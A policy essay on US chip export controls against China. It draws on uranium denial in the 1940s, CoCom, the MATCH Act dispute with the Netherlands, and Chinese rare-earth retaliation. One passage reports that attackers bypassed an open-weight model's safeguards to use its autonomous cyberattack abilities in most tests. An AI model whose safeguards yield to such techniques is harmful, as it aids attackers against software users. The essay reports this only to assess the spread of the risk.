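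The lag in months is easy to misread because it can shrink while the controls hold back just as much compute as before. This can happen when efficiency gains speed up AI progress, even if both sides benefit equally. The leader is then moving faster and so reached the rival's current level more recently, though the rival still has a twentieth of the leader's compute.

The growth rate *g* is the easiest of the three inputs to estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They also report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, or about a seventh as much. These figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

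The gap between individual companies can be much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. ByteDance and Alibaba buy many more chips than either, so a tenth of Anthropic's compute is a fair guess for a strong Chinese developer.

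Estimates of *e* vary much more. Epoch AI's literature survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds that efficiency in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, improves several-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more the more compute a developer has. Developers with less compute would therefore benefit less, though Chinese developers train at far larger scales than those experiments did.

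At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability, and finds that the training compute needed halves every two months. (The price of using a model has also dropped very fast, but that reflects cheaper chips and smaller models as well, so it doesn't belong in the formula.)

If compute grows 2.5-fold and efficiency improves threefold each year, the formula gives a lag of about 14 months for a Chinese developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, and about a year for one with a seventh.

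### Why a stock of chips loses value

Half of any amount of uranium-235 remains after 700 million years, so a state that collects 10 tons a year has 100 tons after ten years. A bomb built from it also doesn't become weaker when another country builds more bombs.

Chips wear out, so if a rival gets the same number past the controls each year, its stock stops growing once as many chips fail each year as arrive.

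Long before a chip fails, it loses value relative to what others have. Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's compute and gets no more chips, but none of its existing ones fail. If the leader's compute triples every year, the country's share falls to about 1 per cent of the leader's after two years. The country still benefits from better algorithms, so if these triple efficiency every year, its lag grows by six months a year, from 13 months to 25 over the same two years. To stay 13 months behind, it would need to add three times as much compute each year as it did the year before.

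Real forecasts give a similar result. The higher estimate of China's smuggled, rented and licensed chips equals about a tenth of Nvidia's output for 2026, but only about a fortieth of its forecast output for 2028.

Old chips are still useful, though, and they don't necessarily get cheaper. The price of an H200 server on China's unofficial market roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, even though Nvidia had newer chips on sale. An old chip does as many calculations as when it was new, and a company that can't buy anything better will pay a lot for one. A stock of chips keeps much of its value for years if a country wants to run today's models for its factories and offices. It loses value fastest when the country is trying to match the best models elsewhere.

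### How far behind Chinese models are

The measured gaps are much shorter than a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

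Such figures depend a good deal on the date used. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. On 23 October, when customers could already use it online, the lag was 52 days. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that only one model scored higher on another index at Kimi's launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 points to Kimi's 55.

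Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on general capability since January 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The UK's AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a much larger gap on those with private questions.

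| What the test measures | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, British government tests | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
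| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The gap has been fairly steady. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025, though AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity narrowed from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The formula gives a steady lag when the rival's share of compute doesn't change, and Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the share hasn't changed.

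Chips don't fully explain any of these gaps. Amazon, which can buy all the chips it can pay for, released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo was 175 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly three times Kimi's lag at release. Amazon may not have been trying to build the strongest model it could, but a company can have a great deal of compute and still trail a Chinese company that has less.

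### Why the lag is shorter than the formula gives

The formula can also be used to estimate a developer's compute from how far it lags behind the leader. If compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, a developer three months behind should have 58 per cent of the leader's compute, and one six and a half months behind should have 30 per cent. Moonshot almost certainly has far less. Either Chinese developers get more out of each chip than the leaders do, or the tests understate how far behind they are, and probably both are true.

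The best-known way to get more out of each chip is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves some of the work of discovering how to produce those answers. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

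Distillation works less well the smaller the new model is. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. Distillation also can't replace the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, which itself takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute several-fold, but doesn't close it.

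That guess fits the evidence surprisingly well. If distillation makes a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute three times as efficient, the developer has the equivalent of 30 per cent of the leader's compute, and the formula gives a lag of six and a half months. If it makes the developer five times as efficient, the lag is just under four months. These lags are close to the measured gaps in cybersecurity and in general capability. However, the inputs are uncertain enough that the match could be luck. MIRI's sixtyfold rate would also explain the gaps without a separate allowance for distillation, because a record of the models that used the least compute to reach each level already includes models that learned from stronger ones.

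The extent of Moonshot's own reliance on distillation is disputed. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling on a wide scale. Moonshot credits its own architecture for the earlier Kimi K3. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the columnist 佘 (2026) points out that K3.1 Pro still improved after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and treats this as a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

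The timing supports a weaker version of that argument. K3.1 Pro appeared 52 days after the Claude model it matched, and Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months. Moonshot is therefore very unlikely to have built the whole model on that Claude model's outputs, but it could have used them in the last stage of training, or outputs it had collected from older models. The same column concedes that Chinese companies had released no flagship model since late July, which many people took as a sign that the new defences were working.

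Published methods also help rivals. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But leading developers can use their rivals' methods too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a 2019 technique that let models handle long texts with some loss of quality, and later techniques that recovered most of that loss. One of the later techniques, MLA, came from DeepSeek, and anyone can use it.

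Foreign compute also shortens the lag by raising the rival's share. If smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of the compute Chinese developers use, losing all of them would set those developers back by only about four months, under the formula's assumptions.

The rest of the discrepancy comes from the tests. The gap is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because developers can train, on purpose or not, on questions that resemble the public ones. Distilled models may be especially prone to this. Old tests also understate the gap once the leader is near the maximum score and can't pull further ahead. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses different benchmarks for different periods and rescales the scores. It shows DeepSeek V3 matching GPT-4o in December 2024, by which time OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models.

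Published comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies typically hold back a model for three months longer than Chinese companies do, a measured lag of three months is really six. No good public record shows how long either side waits.

Distillation makes the follower depend on the leader. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, including distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. It asks what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which the present lag doesn't show. A developer that owes most of its progress to stronger models would slow down too, whereas one with good methods and chips of its own would catch up and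 pass the American companies.

### If one level of capability is enough

AI resembles the bomb when the danger depends on whether a rival can do a particular thing at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported similar abilities in an open-weight model from Zhipu AI. Attackers could get round that model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of tests.

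Denial delays a danger of this kind only for as long as the rival lags behind. If the rival's model is then used in an attack, the victims are helped little by the fact that the best American model has become much better in the meantime. The delay can still be useful, as the years before the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 could have been. Anthropic's partners used their time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

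A threshold in AI is also harder to defend than the one for a bomb, because it keeps falling. The Soviet Union's reactors needed about as much uranium in 1948 as they would have needed in 1945. If a capability takes 100,000 chips to train today and efficiency improves threefold a year, it will take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Epoch AI warns that small groups could therefore train models with dangerous abilities soon after the leading companies do. Even if controls can keep a country from getting a million chips, they may not be able to stop a small group from getting a thousand. A group that can download an open-weight model, however, doesn't need to train one.

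A different kind of threshold would make denial more valuable. Some researchers expect that AI will at some point speed up AI research so much that whoever reaches that point first keeps pulling ahead. A rival that arrived five months later might then never catch up, so even a short lag would matter a lot. The two sides would also have different values of *e* in the formula. If the leader's efficiency improved fourfold a year and the rival's threefold, the rival would lose a quarter of its effective share every year, even with a constant share of the world's chips.

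Nobody knows how close this is. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said that what OpenAI and Anthropic have published is not very strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on its coding agent every month. Epoch AI expects the effect to grow in the next few years and thinks it could widen the gap between companies with a lot of compute and those with little.

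### Training a model and serving its users

A country needs compute to train a model and to run it for everyone who wants to use it. Of these, training comes closer to having a threshold. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that the totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, roughly 2 per cent of China's projected total. The paper concluded that China could match those runs while being far behind overall.

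This is a good reason not to judge the controls by national totals alone, but it probably makes a rival's task look too easy. The projected Chinese total included slowed-down Nvidia chips, as well as Huawei chips, on which DeepSeek has failed to complete a training run. A developer also needs compute for more than a single large run. Epoch AI finds that most of the compute AI companies use for research goes to experiments, including at MiniMax and Zhipu AI. A developer with enough chips for one big run and few to spare would have to guess at choices that its American competitors can test.

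How many users a company can serve depends on its total computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The shortage extends beyond China. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an estimate that the number of tokens the world can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

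Publishing a model's weights partly gets around a shortage of chips, since companies elsewhere can then run the model on their own. This helps Moonshot win users abroad, but it doesn't help a factory in Chengdu that needs the work done on Chinese computers. If China and the United States had equally good models and the United States had seven times the compute, it could run about seven times as many copies to write software, do research or plan military operations. A rival three months behind on benchmarks can therefore be much further behind in how much it can do with its models.

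If China is denied chips, the limit on how much AI it can use is likely to last longer than the limit on the quality of its best model. Distillation and published methods help to make a good model, but they do much less to supply the chips needed to run it a billion times a day.

### How long the supply of chips will matter

Critics argue that the controls come too late if AI advances quickly and do little good if it advances slowly. A chip factory takes years to build, so if AI transforms the economy or the military balance by 2028, the factories that matter already exist or are under construction. If the change takes until the late 2030s, China will have had time to build its own industry. By then AI would have spread everywhere, and the countries that use it best would gain the most, whoever makes the chips. Critics add that chips tend to go to whoever pays most, and that a ban mainly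 raises the cost of moving them.

Defenders reply that this argument ignores the years in between, when the controls can have the most effect. Controls on finished chips work fairly quickly. A developer needs perhaps six to twelve months to obtain and install chips and another six to eighteen to train a model on them, so a change in the rules affects Chinese models after one to two and a half years. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer, and a new restriction might not affect models until about 2030. Defenders also doubt that the use of AI can be separated from the supply of chips, because whoever owns the chips can decide who rents them.

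The defenders are more convincing about controls on finished chips, which can take effect soon enough under almost any forecast except the very shortest. The critics have a stronger case against new controls on chipmaking machines, because someone who expects the decisive developments by 2029 has little reason to accept the diplomatic friction caused by restrictions that start to matter in 2030.

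People who agree that the controls matter disagree about when. CSIS thought that China could keep up in the near term by combining smuggled, slowed-down and domestic chips, but not once a single model needed millions of chips. Epoch AI expects the controls to stop the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but is less sure about later years, when Chinese factories may catch up.

The production forecasts support Epoch AI's view of the next few years. Huawei's chips for 2026 have less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and with only Chinese memory the figure for 2028 would be about 1 per cent. After that, the gap depends as much on the leaders' growth as on China's. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's would have to grow fourfold a year for five years to rise from 1 per cent of Nvidia's to 10 per cent. If limits on money or electricity slowed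 Nvidia's growth to 30 per cent a year, Huawei's output would only have to roughly double each year.

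## Keeping allies in line and absorbing retaliation

Controls on chipmaking machines take years to work and depend on the support of foreign governments throughout. An American ban achieves little if a company in another country fills the order.

The harm one defector can do depends on what it sells. If several countries sell the same input, any one of them can supply the target alone. This was true of uranium, because metal from Swedish shale works as well in a reactor as metal from the Congo. If each country makes a different essential part, a defector can supply only its own, and the target still can't finish the product.

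Suppose three countries each have an 80 per cent chance of sticking to the policy. If they all sell the same input, denial works only if all three stick to the policy, which has a 51 per cent chance. If each is the only source of a different part, denial fails only if all three abandon it, which has a less than 1 per cent chance. Governments watch each other, so their choices aren't really independent, but the difference is large enough that it would remain after accounting for this.

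Denying chips requires every supplier at a given stage of chipmaking to cooperate, but it can still work if some suppliers at other stages defect.

| Stage | Countries whose firms would all have to refuse |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan |
| Leading-edge processors | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States |

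China can already make passable processors, so the production stages that matter most are the ones where it is still weak. Memory currently limits Huawei's output, so South Korea could do more than Taiwan to relieve the shortage. Denying China EUV machines depends on the Dutch government alone, which makes the policy easy to arrange but gives the Dutch a lot of bargaining power.

### What Belgium got for its uranium

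The Combined Development Trust had an easier job with its partners because it was buying what they had to sell. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) sets out the terms for the Congo's ore. The agreement opens with the principle that all uranium, wherever it lies, should come under effective control "for the protection of civilization". The American and British governments promised to help the mining company get what it needed to reopen the mine. In return, Belgium gave them first refusal on all the Congo's uranium until the Trust's first contract was complete and for ten years afterwards.

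Belgium's main sacrifice was a future one, since no uranium energy industry existed in 1944. It promised not to use its uranium for energy without American and British agreement, in exchange for a share "on equitable terms" if those governments ever used Congolese ore commercially as a source of energy. Denial also brought a large customer to the mine, which had closed in 1937 for lack of demand. The Trust worked in much the same way in Portugal, where State Department minutes from December 1945 record an effort to get complete control of deposits large enough for "extensive experimental work".

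Even a well-paid partner wanted more over time. Arneson's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes a visit from Paul van Zeeland, the Belgian foreign minister, in September 1949. Van Zeeland had recently told the Secretary of State that he had nothing to raise about the agreement for the time being. Then President Truman announced the Soviet bomb test, and within days Van Zeeland asked to re-examine the clauses on first refusal and energy. He asked about a research reactor in Belgium, or in the Congo if Belgium wasn't safe enough, or places for Belgian scientists in the American programme.

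Secrecy had also become awkward for him. In August the Belgian prime minister had assured Parliament that there was no secret treaty to deliver uranium. Van Zeeland and his ambassador spent part of the meeting satisfying themselves that the document was an "agreement" and not a treaty.

### Sweden's answer in 1945

Sweden was neutral, and Groves estimated that it held 40 per cent of the large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop. In the summer of 1945 the American and British governments asked it to promise that no uranium would leave the country without their consent. Johnson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Minister in Sweden (Johnson)*, records that Östen Undén, the new foreign minister, said his government could control the ore immediately, since Swedish law already required export licences. But Undén would not commit himself to a foreign veto, and after reading the draft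 he remarked that it "went a long way".

Johnson objected that Sweden could later change a system it alone controlled. The two men avoided discussing the Soviet Union directly, though both knew it was the subject. Undén suggested that Johnson doubted Sweden's ability to resist pressure for licences. Johnson replied that someone might be tempted to apply such pressure because the ore was known to exist.

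Sweden gave its formal answer in a note of 11 September 1945, and three years later the American embassy still expected it to keep the commitments in that note. *The Ambassador in Sweden (Matthews) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* reported that the Swedes had also cooperated promptly over equipment, helping in a case involving ceramic kilns for Czechoslovakia and guaranteeing not to re-export a type of vacuum pump. They would not sell uranium to the United States either, because that would have compromised their neutrality. The United States therefore got most of the denial it wanted, as long as Sweden made the decisions itself.

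A refusal would have been serious because Sweden was planning a plant to extract 20 to 35 tons of uranium a year from shale. A buyer who took its whole output would have had Groves's minimum stock of 100 tons in three to five years, whatever the Trust bought elsewhere. The embassy considered the Swedish nuclear programme purely economic, but *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin*, a study published by the Swedish nuclear regulator, finds that the political elite also had plans for nuclear weapons, so Sweden could keep uranium from a rival and still want it for itself.

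Matthews wanted Washington to draw Sweden away from neutrality by withholding important military equipment and explaining "sadly not nastily" that America had to save such equipment for its friends. But he hoped the need for uranium would never be urgent enough to require drastic action.

### The MATCH Act

The Dutch position in 2026 is close to Undén's. The Netherlands has restricted some immersion machines under its own licensing system since 2023, and it objects to letting Washington decide, as a bill before Congress would. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the bill, the MATCH Act, in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, Stanciuc explains, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their equipment. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed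 U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) identifies the targets as immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China.

The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. ASML would probably comply, since it develops its EUV light source in California and has large American customers. But if the United States carried out its threat to cut ASML off from American parts, it would also stop the machines that Intel and TSMC are waiting for.

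The bill's sponsors are trying to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, which often carries measures that might stall on their own. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news report of 5 December, expects a final vote before the year-end recess. The two chambers still have to agree on a text. The wording was under negotiation in late November, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026), from a Chinese technology site.

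The main thing to watch in those talks is servicing, which the Senate's version would end for immersion machines in China. China's two big memory makers have stockpiled enough of ASML's machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a ban on new sales would affect them slowly. Without maintenance, their yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. (Ending service could also help Chinese toolmakers in the longer run.)

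Dutch officials have objected in unusually strong terms. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The quarrel is real, though the outlet belongs to the Chinese state and has a strong interest in publicising disputes between allies. Members of the Dutch parliament back the government, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on controls together. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, even voiced his objections during a visit to Beijing. A senior European official told reporters that the White House, when challenged, says the bill is Congress's own initiative.

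Japan has been quieter, although Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same rules. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom in the Texas National Security Review, notes that Japan avoids naming China in its controls and balked when Washington wanted them to cover chipmaking chemicals. As of 2025, South Korea had passed no chip controls of its own, though its companies followed the American ones. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC received American waivers for their factories in China.

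The bill does address a real problem. American toolmakers already face tighter restrictions than their foreign competitors, and each ally has reason to fear that another will take the business it gives up. A common rule removes that fear. The Dutch don't dispute this, but they want to negotiate the rule rather than have it imposed on them with a deadline.

### What ASML would lose

Estimates of ASML's dependence on China vary partly because they measure different things. CSIS reports that China accounted for 27 per cent of the company's total revenue. IO+ puts the share at 33 per cent of the €32.7 billion total for 2025, or almost €11 billion, which looks too high. Its percentage probably refers to machine sales alone, a third of which is about €8 billion, and that amount fits better with the CSIS figure. China's share has since fallen to about 20 per cent.

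Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. At 2025 levels, the lost revenue would be nearly €5 billion. That is more than half of what ASML earns from service and upgrades worldwide, so the estimate presumably includes machines that ASML could no longer sell. JPMorgan expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, about half of the share that now comes from China, so it seems to assume that ASML would keep some Chinese business or make up part of the loss with other customers.

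ASML could survive a loss of that size, especially during an AI boom, but the two policies treat a partner very differently. The $37.5 million that Groves deposited for the Trust would be very roughly $650 million in today's money. China bought about fifteen times that amount in machines and service from ASML in 2025 alone. To treat ASML as the Trust treated Union Minière, Washington would have to buy those machines itself every year and find a use for them.

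Smaller compensation might be more practical, though the MATCH Act relies on a threat instead. The United States could guarantee orders, share research costs or let allies take part in its own programmes, as Belgium once hoped it would.

### What CoCom achieved

CoCom, which coordinated Western export controls from 1950 until 1994, gives the longest record of how such coalitions behave. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that CoCom's lists of controlled goods grew, its members let some of those goods through, and the United States, which led it, quarrelled with the other members.

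The export control lists grew because civilian technology was hard to separate from military technology. In the late 1970s the Pentagon listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, emphasising manufacturing know-how. In the 1980s it insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The chip controls have grown too. In October 2023 the United States extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

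The study treats the list's growth as a weakness because each addition gives more companies a reason to object. That seems right about personal computers. It is less convincing about memory, Huawei's main shortage, because a list unchanged since 2022 would not have covered it.

The best-known leak in CoCom's controls came from companies in two member countries. Soviet buyers wanted computer-controlled milling machines, which the Japanese company Toshiba Machine refused to sell until it learned that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, then supplied machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987. France defended its own sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom didn't work very well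 anyway.

Members also weakened the rules legally by asking CoCom for exceptions, which ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. The United States asked for many itself, so it was in a poor position to refuse others. Dutch and German politicians now make a similar complaint when they point out that Nvidia may sell AI chips to China while ASML faces a ban.

The worst quarrel was over a pipeline for Soviet gas. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions and applied them to European companies working on the project. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts, which they did, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. The Dutch government would probably not give ASML the same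 order, since ASML depends far more on American technology than those firms did. But the Dutch government could refuse to help enforce the rules, or cooperate less on later American requests.

CoCom may still have delayed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated, using documents from inside the KGB, that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later, and it blamed Soviet theft for the decline.

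These figures are hard to reconcile, because the whole lead Mountain estimated is at most half the later estimate. Both came from officials with an interest in the answer, since Mountain was judging his own programme and the Pentagon of the 1980s wanted stricter enforcement. Mountain also didn't say how much of the lead the controls had produced. If they accounted for even half of it, they delayed the Soviet Union by one to two and a half years, probably longer than the shortage of uranium did.

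### Is China better at using what it gets?

The Soviet Union was very good at obtaining Western technology. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were working on it. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Soviet Union was much worse at using what it obtained. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and they risked missing them if they installed a new process. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, the West was using newer technology. One group of plant managers made British suppliers of chemical equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns.

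China doesn't have this handicap. Its companies compete with each other and have suppliers and customers all over the world. They account for about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and make a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. If the Soviet Union lagged mainly because of its economy, CoCom's controls contributed less to that lag, and the same controls would hold China back less.

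Camba (2026) replies in *The Burn and the Choke*, an article in War on the Rocks, that Chinese firms learned telecommunications and electric cars from foreign companies that built factories in China and trained local suppliers. Chip controls are meant to cut off this kind of learning. China's success in industries that were open to it therefore shows how well it absorbs technology it can reach, which is as much an argument for restricting access as against it. China's slow progress in lithography supports Camba's view.

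The reply is stronger for EUV than for immersion DUV, because Chinese engineers already work with ASML's immersion machines every day, so China has the access to them that Camba says the controls deny.

CoCom's critics also judge it by a demanding standard. The study says the embargo failed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival, but it also quotes Philip Hanson, whose research it treats as authoritative, as concluding that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military development. It acknowledges that controls on a chokepoint work best in the short term. A government that wants only a few years' lead in AI could look at the same history and decide to impose chip controls.

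### Raw materials as China's weapon

The Soviet Union could do little to punish the countries that denied it uranium, because it supplied nothing they couldn't replace. Its most important export to them was manganese, which American steelmakers bought in large quantities. When Soviet shipments fell in the late 1940s, the steelmakers found other suppliers in India and Africa. Even later in the Cold War, the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade.

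China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It also refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) sets out which Chinese controls still apply to rare earths, and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) covers separate restrictions on other minerals.

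| Chinese controls | What they cover | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on sales to the United States | Critical minerals such as gallium, germanium and antimony | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force; exporters need a licence for each sale |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, and some battery and graphite materials | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

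On 29 September 2025, the Trump administration extended its export restrictions to the foreign affiliates of blacklisted companies. China responded ten days later by announcing its broadest controls yet, which also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. This copied the American practice that the Dutch now complain about. After talks in Busan, South Korea, each side suspended its new measures for a year.

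On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of the new rare earth controls was due to lapse, China extended it by two months. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the extension also covers industrial diamonds. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met the following week, their third meeting of the year according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). On 24 November China also extended its suspension of the other mineral restrictions by two months. It has not suspended the April 2025 licences.

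China's retaliation has won concessions from the United States without China having to make a better chip. By August 2025 the United States had again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip design software, reportedly in exchange for easier access to minerals. New Chinese controls that October led the United States to suspend its rule on affiliates. The United States has also paused its blacklisting because it fears further retaliation.

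China can intimidate American allies more easily than it can intimidate the United States. It has warned South Korea not to sell equipment containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. ASML could also face legal trouble in China, whose blocking rules can penalise a company for obeying foreign sanctions. If the Dutch government accepted the MATCH Act, it would therefore risk Chinese retaliation on top of ASML's lost sales.

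### Which side can hold out longer

Camba argues that China's control of rare earths will erode long before American control of chips does. Buyers start looking for other sources as soon as a seller cuts them off. When China restricted rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold, and Japan invested in mines and factories elsewhere. The United States has reserves of about 1.8 million tons, and Australia and Brazil each report tens of millions. Western chemists developed the main refining methods decades ago. New plants in several countries could reduce China's advantage considerably by the early 2030s.

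China's retaliation also hurts its own magnet makers, which buy the same refined metals as foreign magnet makers. The price of one important metal rose about 40 per cent inside China in August 2025 after shipments were disrupted.

The history of uranium supports Camba. Rare earths, like uranium, are fairly common in rock. China leads because it accepted low prices and heavy pollution when others wouldn't, and a government that stops worrying about cost can mine and refine them elsewhere. That would take longer than it took the Soviet Union to mine uranium in Saxony, if only because democracies can't use forced labour or ignore people living nearby. Once a new refinery works, it stays useful because dysprosium doesn't improve from year to year, whereas a Chinese chip factory has to keep catching up as chips improve.

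Other parts of the argument are weaker. Camba expects Chinese purchases of American chips to fund the next generation and so keep China dependent, but China has since turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s. Camba also admits that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will be slow to replace, because they are hard to separate and the market is small. China never suspended its licence requirements for these metals.

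The main difficulty is that China's leverage over rare earths doesn't need to last long to be useful. Carmakers hold up to about a year's stock of rare earths and magnets, and American defence stockpiles would last several months. Even the fastest chip controls take a year or more to affect Chinese AI models. In a full confrontation, Western factories could therefore start to close before Chinese laboratories fell much further behind. If China's leverage stays strong only until the early 2030s, it will still cover most of the period when chip controls are likely to matter most.

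If Congress passes the MATCH Act before the recess, allies will have until about the end of May 2027 to match the American rules. China's suspensions of its own controls run out on 10 and 27 January, so it can bring the controls back, or threaten to, months before the Dutch and Japanese governments have to decide whether to match.

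## Predicting when a denied country will succeed

How much to ask of allies depends on how long denial is likely to last. In the 1940s, most American officials expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came, partly because they thought the Soviet Union had too little uranium.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin recounts three different estimates Groves gave within three months of 1945 of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September he told a War Department meeting that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on its effort. In November he told the Senate 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter", if the work was completely secret.

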